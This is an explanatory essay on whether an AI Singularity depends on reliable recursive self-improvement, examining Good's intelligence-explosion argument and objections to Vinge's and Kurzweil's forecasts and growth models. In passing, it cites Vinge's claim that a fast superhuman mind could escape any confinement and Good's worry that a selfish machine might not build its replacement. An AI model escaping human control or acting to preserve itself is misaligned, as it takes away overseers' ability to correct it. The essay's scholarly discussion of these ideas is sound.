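# Whether an AI Singularity requires reliable self-improvement, and the objections to Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts

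## The Singularity and the idea that intelligence can feed on itself

The Singularity is a hypothetical event in which intelligence beyond the human level transforms the world faster than people can follow. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil made the two best-known predictions of it. Both relied on the idea of positive feedback, in which each advance in intelligence or technology helps bring about the next one sooner.

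Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term "Singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and returned to it at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the new intelligences to create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology improves exponentially because each generation of methods helps create the next. He expected people to merge with their technology, and he described the Singularity as change so rapid and deep that it would rupture human history.

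### Good's argument

Both men drew on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

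Good had already described the idea in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Good (1962) considered the objection that a selfish machine might not design its own replacement, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In the 1965 paper, he judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the failed forecast does not count against his argument about what would happen once such a machine existed.

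In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the step that Good passed over quickly. In his reconstruction, a machine more intelligent than people will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first such machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

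This reasoning implies that each machine is more intelligent than the last, but not by how much. Suppose that on an invented scale the most intelligent person scores 100, the first ultraintelligent machine 110, its successor 115, and the next 117.5, with each later gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. An endless series of improvements therefore amounts to an explosion only under further assumptions about the size of the gains and the time between them.

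### Feedback and the shapes of growth

Feedback occurs when the output of a process returns to it as input. It is positive when that input pushes the process further in the same direction, whether or not the result is good. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of a microphone too near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, the speaker plays it louder, the microphone picks up the louder sound, and soon a howl fills the room. Each trip round the loop takes time, and Ord notes that with 30 metres between microphone and speaker, the volume would climb in steps of about a tenth of a second.

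Whether a microphone and speaker howl depends on how much sound survives each trip around the loop. If every sound returns at twice its strength, the volume runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the speaker can go no louder. If every sound returns at half its strength, the echoes add 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and the total never exceeds twice the original. Both cases involve positive feedback, but only the first produces a runaway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made the same point with a nuclear chain reaction in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that an explosion needs each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

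Arguments about the Singularity often depend on which kind of growth a writer has in mind. Steady growth adds the same amount in every period, as when someone puts ten pounds a week into a jar. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the time it takes to double stays constant. Kurzweil likes to illustrate it with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. Half the board comes to about 4 billion grains, one large field's worth, and the whole board comes to about 18 million trillion.

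In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996 that Chalmers quotes. Suppose computer speed doubles for every two years of design work, and human-level AI takes over the design. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. However many doublings follow, they all happen within four years of the start.

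Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a machine that thinks faster doesn't necessarily think better. Either could happen without the other, but together they reinforce each other. If each redesign made the machine 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast, its speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the same four years.

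### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One meaning of "singularity" is a limit to prediction. Vinge described the event as a point where "our models must be discarded", and he traced the usage to a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) also uses the word loosely, for a point where our models break. Yudkowsky's essay gives the reason for this limit in its strongest form. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play chess at its level, and by the same logic nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent.

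"Singularity" can also mean the intelligence explosion itself, the rapid rise in intelligence over successive generations of machines that Good described. Chalmers treats this as the core meaning and leaves open whether speed would also explode, or whether anything would go to infinity. Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, defines a singularity as what the explosion would produce, a fundamental discontinuity in human history.

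In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity is a vertical asymptote, where the quantity a model describes goes to infinity at a definite point in time, as computer speed does at the four-year mark in Solomonoff's example. The asymptote is a property of the equation, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on such models expects the infinity to happen. Researchers generally assume that the model will stop fitting before that date, because of physical limits or some factor it leaves out, and they claim only that it may fit well for a long time beforehand. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without having a vertical asymptote.

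The three need not occur together. On Vinge's reasoning, one machine far more intelligent than people would make the future unpredictable without any intelligence explosion, even if it never improved itself or built a successor. An intelligence explosion could level off at some physical limit far above the human level, without anything becoming infinite. And a model can have a vertical asymptote without including machines. Ord cites 1993 work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over very long stretches of history the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's equations for this growth go to infinity at a finite date.

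The distinction also matters for reading Vinge and Kurzweil, who are often lumped together. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates at the Singularity "remain finite", however large, and he thought people could say meaningful things about life beyond it. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky pointed out that extending today's computing trends to 2099 contradicts both the strong claim about unpredictability and the strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which progress stops following the old curve once machines do the thinking.

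### Recursive self-improvement

The process behind an intelligence explosion is now usually called recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI repeatedly helps to make better AI, by changing itself or by building a successor, with or without human help. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the "self" as purely structural: the process refers back to itself because AI contributes to the research that produces AI. Ord uses the term just as broadly. He includes systems that edit their own files and systems that build entirely new ones, whether people still do almost all the work or none of it. He also includes cases where the gains soon peter out.

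The improvement can also come from sources other than rewritten code. *From AGI to ASI* lists better code and designs, including chip designs, as the narrowest of three routes. It describes two others: AI systems can produce better training data for their successors, and many systems can divide labour and specialise so that the group achieves more than its members could alone.

By this broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, because AI helps engineers write the code for the next model. Such a loop can be weak, though, so its existence doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will follow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a much higher bar for a software-driven explosion. The loop must become strong enough to sustain itself, so that AI progress accelerates even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute (processing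 power) don't grow.

### The positive-feedback premise, step by step

Vinge, Kurzweil and Good share the positive-feedback premise, the claim that each gain in intelligence or technology makes further gains come faster. For AI, the argument for it is as follows.

1. People build an AI system that can do a useful part of the work of improving AI.
2. More intelligence gives a system more power to improve itself or to design a successor. (Disputed.)
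3. Someone or something can recognise which of the proposed changes are real improvements, and keeps those. (Disputed.)
4. The gains do not shrink, or become harder to find, faster than the growing power to improve can make up for. (Disputed.)
5. Therefore each gain in intelligence makes further gains come faster.

Enough repetitions of step 5 would amount to an intelligence explosion, so long as nothing interrupts them. Chalmers calls the possible interruptions defeaters, by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination to continue, and deliberate prevention. A war or a ban could stop the process without showing that any step of the argument was false.

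Good's definition makes step 2 seem more certain than it is, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity surpasses them at AI research by definition. But real systems have uneven abilities. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could contribute nothing to the design of a better chess computer, so some kinds of intelligence can increase without any gain in the ability to improve intelligence. Step 2 holds only if the abilities that improve are the ones AI research uses.

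The definition hides step 3 in the same way, since checking a design is also an intellectual activity. But a system that checks designs better than people do may still not check them well enough, because designs may become harder to check as they become more advanced. Step 3 does not require the system to judge its own work. The evaluator, meaning whatever decides whether a change stays, can be a test, a mathematical proof or a human engineer. Natural selection works without any understanding, by trying variants out in the world. Vinge contrasts its slowness with the human ability to run through possibilities in the head, which he thought solved many problems thousands of times faster. A slow evaluator may still be reliable, but it would hold back the acceleration that step 5 asserts.

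The series that never reaches 120 undermines step 4. Thorstad (2022) also attacks this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are scientifically implausible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is based on interviews with leading researchers who build systems to automate AI research, describes the field as divided over whether recursive improvement and intelligence explosions are possible.

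Part of that disagreement may come down to measurement. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, an assumption Chalmers makes openly and for simplicity. Even granting that assumption, growth that looks exponential on one measure can look linear on another, an objection Everitt and colleagues attribute to the computer scientist Toby Walsh. For example, scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 double at each step, but on a logarithmic scale, which counts the doublings, the same four systems score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who claims that the gains are or are not shrinking therefore has to specify which measure they are using.

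## Vinge's account and the objections to it

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His forecast that a superhuman mind will appear rests mainly on the growth of computer hardware, while his argument about what would follow rests partly on feedback.

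### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
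- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge treated the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But he also wrote that the routes through AI, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware, so those three could easily fail together.

Vinge inferred from decades of steady hardware improvement that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. To keep his forecast from moving later as time passed, Vinge gave specific dates, 2005 to 2030.

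The weak point in this inference was that nobody knew how much computing a brain does. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. Vinge also expected the software to take many false starts, so that thinking machines would come only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains.

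Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely easier than AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and building interfaces that did not tie the user to one spot. Of all his suggestions, he thought the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing fastest. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a lightly edited version of the essay, also discusses direct links to the brain. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, but that adding a high-bandwidth channel to an adult brain would be far harder.

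Intelligence amplification has no obvious endpoint. Vinge counted every improvement in people's access to information as, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence. On that view, superhuman intelligence could arrive in such small steps that no one could say which year it arrived.

### From one superhuman mind to a runaway

Vinge argued that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. This requires only one superhuman mind, or many copies of it, working on science and technology. The mind never has to improve itself or build a successor.

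Vinge next described a feedback process, in which he saw "no reason" why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. This is Good's argument, which Vinge quoted, plus the claim that each round takes less time than the last. But the absence of a known obstacle is weak evidence that a process will happen, and the positive support Vinge offered was an analogy with evolution.

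Vinge later described the analogy in three stages, which the economist Robin Hanson quoted in 1998. In the first, trials happened slowly in the world, through natural selection. In the second, people could run much faster trials in their heads. The third stage is computers, which can run some simulations faster than brains can. Vinge thought the resulting speed-up would look almost vertical compared with human history.

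The analogy gives some reason to expect a large jump whenever a faster way of testing ideas appears, but much less reason to expect one jump to cause the next, because people did not gain their advantage over natural selection by redesigning their own brains. Faster simulation also helps only where it is accurate. A chess program can explore positions entirely in simulation, but a chemist with an unreliable model of a reaction still has to run the experiment.

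Vinge warned against treating speed as intelligence. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". He thought even such a mind would be impossible to confine, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would have years of subjective time to devise an escape. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind from a faster human-like mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a human insight after a thousand subjective years. If not, a loop that only makes minds faster would produce only weak superhumanity, however many times it ran.

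Vinge was inconsistent about whether the runaway is part of the Singularity or a result of it. In the 1993 essay, he called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity in one passage and said the same of the intellectual runaway in another. Replying to critics in 1998, he reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. He did not mention feedback in either claim, and he described the near-vertical speed-up as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

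### If the Singularity does not happen

Vinge did not think governments could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, and a ban would only ensure that someone else gained it first. He did take technical obstacles seriously. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against the possibility of machine minds, and Vinge accepted that there might never be a Singularity if they were right, or if neurons turned out to be far more powerful than people believed.

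In that case, he expected hardware improvement to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful computers and superb signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted.

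This scenario shows that Vinge's forecast relied on a kind of feedback even before the first superhuman mind, because the hardware trend stops unless computers help design their successors. Damien Sullivan described this loop in a post to the 1998 debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). An engineer uses one chip to design a faster one, which then helps with the next. Sullivan doubted that anyone could build current chips without their predecessors. He saw no reason for the loop to turn the existing exponential growth into explosive growth, though exponential growth was enough for Vinge's dates.

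Hardware did not level off on that schedule. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, could still speak of a long period of exponential growth in hardware performance. By then he had been worrying about software for several years. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never come, and gave them a principle he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) According to the counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware:

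effectiveness = constant × log(hardware power)

Under this rule, each tenfold increase in hardware power adds the same amount to software's effectiveness. Hardware 10 times as powerful as a baseline might give an effectiveness of 1, 100 times as powerful would give 2, and 1,000 times as powerful would give 3. Exponential growth in hardware would bring only linear growth in what computers can do. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had given no way to measure effectiveness. But he took the possibility seriously. When he ranked the outcomes in September 1998, he put a very fast takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first, and no Singularity, because people never learn to manage complexity in software, second.

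Vinge (2007) described this failure in detail in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation. In his scenario, people never learn how to "do the software", and projects meant to exploit more powerful hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same time. Customers stop demanding better hardware because nobody can use it, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law then fails, even though no physical limit may be in sight, and research on new materials stagnates because there are no new computers to support it. This decline is also positive feedback, since each failure makes the next success harder. Vinge called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

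He then sketched three longer futures without a Singularity. In one, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns, and environmental stress makes it more dangerous. In another, a smaller and richer population enjoys a golden age lasting thousands of years. In a third, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of the talk, the heroes of such a world would include "software dumpster divers" who recovered lost tools. Vinge thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were the best hope for long-term survival. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

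### Why growth should jump at the human level

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains how he tried to get Vinge's claims examined closely. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good and Moravec. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join the discussion for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change.

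Hanson thought the central issue was timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI might appear sometime in the next billion years, and that a world with it would be hard to picture. But Vinge claimed that it would appear within decades and transform the world within a few more years. Hanson gave him credit for admitting that the transition might be slower, but pointed out that this did not support a fast one.

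In the email debate, Hanson took Vinge's reasoning to be that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up, and he raised two problems with it. Progress had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that many things affect progress, and that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total brainpower to matter. If their share kept growing, he argued, they would dominate within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow thousands or millions of times over.

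Hanson answered that even this might mean the economy doubled only every two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. This concedes a lot, because an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while one that doubled every two years would grow roughly a thousandfold in twenty. His better answer was that society has always had more ideas than it could put into practice, so the rate at which it absorbs change has long limited growth. Faster thinking alone would not remove that limit.

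Hanson also distinguished a jump in output from a rise in the growth rate. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and smarter workers suddenly make it 50% larger. It stays richer, but the jump itself doesn't make it grow by more than 3% the following year. A runaway requires each gain to raise the rate of later gains, and Hanson saw reasons to doubt that this would happen. People tend to make the easiest improvements first. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder too.

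Hanson thought Yudkowsky's story of AI designers who double their own speed in ever shorter intervals was the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but he could not find a version that fit the past. If the pace of hardware improvement depends on all of humanity's computing power, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion as the population tripled after 1930, and it had not. If it depends on the number of people designing hardware, doubling their number should halve the doubling time, and he doubted that anyone expected that. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the story as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a plausible course of events. He still maintained that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone. When Hanson asked what his fast estimates were based on, if not comparison with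 known kinds of growth, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that they came from his own design for such a system.

Max More, a writer on the future of technology, thought human-level AI plausible but asked why it should quickly lead to superhuman AI. Human researchers already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. Vinge replied that most people he had met found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them. He then discussed the possibility that machines would never reach the human level, and introduced Murphy's Counterpoint there. His reply does not answer More's question. Reaching the human level is not enough by itself, so the argument depends on advantages that an AI might have and human researchers lack, such as speed or the ability to alter its own program.

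Sullivan gave another reason to doubt that the human level is special. In the discussion with Finney and colleagues, he wrote that companies already do things no single mind could manage, and that he had heard no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. If such groups count as superhuman intelligences, the Singularity has already happened or is happening now. Vinge recalled a similar remark from an audience member at a 1982 AI conference, who thought humanity and its machines had become one large organism centuries ago. Anyone who accepts Sullivan's description has to explain why superhuman organisations have not produced the very rapid takeoff Vinge thought most likely.

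Hanson was disappointed, and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans. He thought Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were separate beliefs that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend. This is a little harsh, since Vinge had given his analogy with evolution, but nobody in the exchange used that analogy to estimate how fast the change would be.

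### Whether the future would be unknowable

Vinge conceded more on prediction. He had compared people trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected, in Vinge's summary, that a creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Goldfish seem to have no abstract thought at all, so their failure to understand people is weak evidence that people would fail to understand superhumans.

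In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney argued that even creatures without understanding can predict some of what people do. Butterflies, for example, avoid large animals and so escape some of the people who would catch them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without any idea of human society. People might likewise predict the features of a superhuman world that matter most to them, even if they could not understand most of it.

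Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view. He still felt drawn to the strong claim, but defended only a mild one, that progress after the Singularity would be different in kind and harder to understand than progress before it. He also increasingly found a more ordinary picture of superhumans plausible. The self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person's, but with an enormous amount of unconscious processing beneath it, so that it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. This mostly satisfied Hanson that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

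The mild claim gives people a reason to try to steer the future after the Singularity, which would be pointless if nothing about that future could be known. Vinge wrote that if the change came slowly, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death. Even so, he returned to strong language in his 2007 talk, saying that events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

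Another participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed that the Singularity is a horizon, which recedes as people become more intelligent and can see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it that way. He kept the word "Singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because the person at the end of it might not be the same person in any useful sense. He wrote that an embryo becomes a child, but that it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that has seen past its horizon.

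### Vinge's dates in late 2026

More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* records that Vinge died on 20 March 2024, aged 79. His window for the event was still open when he died, and as of October 2026 it has a little over four years left. As he expected, the event did not come before 2005. His other deadline, thirty years from March 1993, passed in March 2023.

Whether Vinge missed that deadline depends on which of his predictions one uses. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, which is hard to test until someone creates it. In the body, he predicted the creation itself. His 2007 talk described a creature that surpasses people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". There is no agreed example of this in late 2026, although AI systems outperform people at many particular tasks. Good's definition of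 an ultraintelligent machine, which Vinge quoted in the 1993 essay, sets almost the same standard. But Vinge did not limit the event to machines, and a reader who counts a skilled person working with today's AI as an amplified intelligence could argue that we have already crossed the threshold.

Vinge also named symptoms to watch for, and one of them has clearly appeared. In 1998 he wrote that if programmers kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, his account of how software would fail. He thought the Singularity was more likely if the most powerful systems instead had to be described in biological terms, perhaps within ten or fifteen years. Leading AI systems now use neural networks, which developers train on data and often have to study by experiment. This counts against Murphy's Counterpoint, but it doesn't show that a runaway will follow. Two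 of his other signs, lasting technological unemployment and research groups that no longer run short of scientists, depend on how much work AI can take over, including AI research itself.

If no superhuman mind appears by the end of 2030, this will count mainly against Vinge's inference from hardware trends, which he used to set his dates. His claim about feedback will remain untested. If such a mind does appear by then but people can still follow the pace of progress afterwards, his prediction of runaway progress will have been wrong, even though his date was right.

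## Kurzweil's account and the objections to it

While Vinge expected superhuman minds to break with the past pace of progress, Kurzweil expected them to continue a trend that began with the first living cells. He called this trend the law of accelerating returns and forecast that it would lead to the Singularity in this century.

### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, he argues, each stage produces methods that make the next stage faster. Cells took billions of years to appear. DNA then provided a way to record evolution's results, and the major changes of the Cambrian period took only tens of millions of years. Homo sapiens evolved in a few hundred thousand years. Human toolmaking then set the pace. Its first steps, such as fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands of years, while the World Wide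 Web spread in a few years. Computer design is the clearest example of the process. People designed the first computers with pen and paper, and designers now use computers to work out many of the details of the next machine.

Kurzweil calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm. Each paradigm improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levels off as it nears its limits, so its progress traces an S-curve. As it levels off, investors put more money into possible replacements, and one of these replacements starts a new S-curve. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, portable radios with transistors were already on sale. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional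 circuits to take over.

He also estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the 25 years after 2001 would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate, and the whole twenty-first century about 20,000 years of it. He seems to have credited each decade with the rate it reaches at its end, since ten years at twice the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to exactly 100. If the rate rises continuously instead, the totals are about 67 years for the first period and about 15,000 for the century. The 25 years ended in 2026, but nobody can check whether they contained a century of progress, because nobody knows how to measure a "year of progress".

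### The mathematics of the law

Computing power is easier to measure. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. His line curved upwards because the doubling time was shrinking. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

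To explain the curve, he built a small model with two quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He made two assumptions:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow at a constant percentage rate. If c₁c₂ is 0.1 per year, they grow by about 10% a year. This positive feedback gives only ordinary exponential growth, which does not match the upward curve on his chart.

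Kurzweil therefore added a third quantity, N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to spending. Suppose it starts at 10% a year and spending doubles every decade. Ten years later the growth rate is 20%, after twenty years 40%, and after thirty years 80%. The doubling time falls from about seven years to less than one. The exact solution is

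W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

where W₀ is the starting stock of knowledge, k its starting growth rate and g the growth rate of spending. This is a double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. The solution printed in Kurzweil's essay is slightly different. It simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only in a straight line. This looks like a slip, since his equation does give the double exponential he claims.

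More importantly, the rising growth rate in Kurzweil's model comes from an assumption about spending. With constant spending, the loop between knowledge and computing never speeds up, however long it runs. Kurzweil's essay describes a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper. But in his equations, spending follows a fixed schedule, regardless of how good computers become.

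### Why the growth stays finite

Kurzweil's mathematics is consistent with his claim that growth rates at the Singularity remain finite. As Ord shows, a double exponential takes infinitely long to reach infinity, so it has no vertical asymptote. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his data has no vertical asymptote either. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and just under eight months in 2050, and it keeps getting shorter without ever reaching zero.

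But small changes to the model would produce a vertical asymptote. If people increased their spending in proportion to computing power, N and V would both be proportional to W, and knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W². If knowledge initially grew at 10% a year, it would become infinite after ten years. Kurzweil's own remarks suggest another change. He calls the assumption V = c₁W conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Ten innovations that each double a computer's speed make it 1,024 times faster, not twenty times. If computing power grows exponentially with knowledge for this reason, knowledge again becomes infinite at a finite date.

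Moravec, who discussed the mathematics of the Singularity with Kurzweil and Vinge in 2003, wrote equations for explosive growth. Ord cites Moravec's 1999 and 2003 versions, in which machine labour speeds up Moore's law, as early examples of the step that allows growth to become infinite. Kurzweil's account lacks a vertical asymptote, then, because of how he chose to model spending and knowledge. The twentieth-century data could not show which kind of model was right, because curves with and without a vertical asymptote can look alike for a long time.

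Kurzweil described the Singularity as the nearly vertical part of the growth curve, and in his 2005 book he wrote of a "knee" at which growth becomes explosive. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected to this in his review of the book, *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He drew the same exponential at four different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. An exponential has no special point at which it takes off, and even a double exponential has no vertical asymptote to supply a date, so anyone who dates the Singularity from such a curve has to choose a threshold.

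### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his thresholds on estimates of the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. According to the 2001 essay, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. Even if the brain does a thousand times more computing than he estimated, his formula delays the first date by less than nine years.

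Kurzweil's two best-known dates are 2029 and 2045. In *So what is the singularity?*, a dialogue from 2005, he predicted that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within 25 years and then far surpass it. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports his $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI would pass as human by 2029. He predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In 2024 he published *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a sequel to his 2005 book, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) still attributes both dates to him.

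Neither date has arrived as of October 2026. A machine that matched people in 2029 would support Kurzweil's timetable but wouldn't test his claim about feedback, because engineers could build it with ordinary human effort. The feedback he describes for later years is more like Good's. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would make themselves more intelligent still. If they reached a million times human speed, an hour of their work would be worth a century of ours.

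### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil argues that change was accelerating before computers existed, using charts of milestones such as the origin of life, the first cities and the printing press. The gaps between milestones shrink over time. One objection is that the person drawing the chart picks the milestones. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil responded by combining lists by many people, so that no single author's choices could create the pattern.

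Modis, who had compiled those lists, wrote in his review that two of the fourteen were not independent. He had supplied the dates for one, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Another list came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only the astronomer Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar gave dates for the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. By Modis's account, Kurzweil then counted an average of thirteen of the lists as another list and claimed fifteen independent sources.

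Even independent lists could share a bias. People remember recent events better than distant ones, and Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, suggests that this alone might explain the crowding. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either of them was. This is a serious objection to the charts, but it does not apply to the computing data, since a machine's speed and price do not depend on how well people remember it.

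Modis also worked out what the milestones would imply if the trend were real. He sorted 302 events into 28 clusters and fitted two curves to the amount of change per milestone. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and less than a year later there would have been infinitely many, because each gap is a little under half the previous one, much as in Solomonoff's example. Kurzweil's milestones, extrapolated this way, therefore have a vertical asymptote, while his equations for computing do not, so the two cannot both describe the same process for long.

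The other curve was an S-curve, in which the pace of change peaked in the 1990s and the next milestone would arrive in 2033. Modis preferred it, though it fit the data only slightly better. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that the same sequence of events could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

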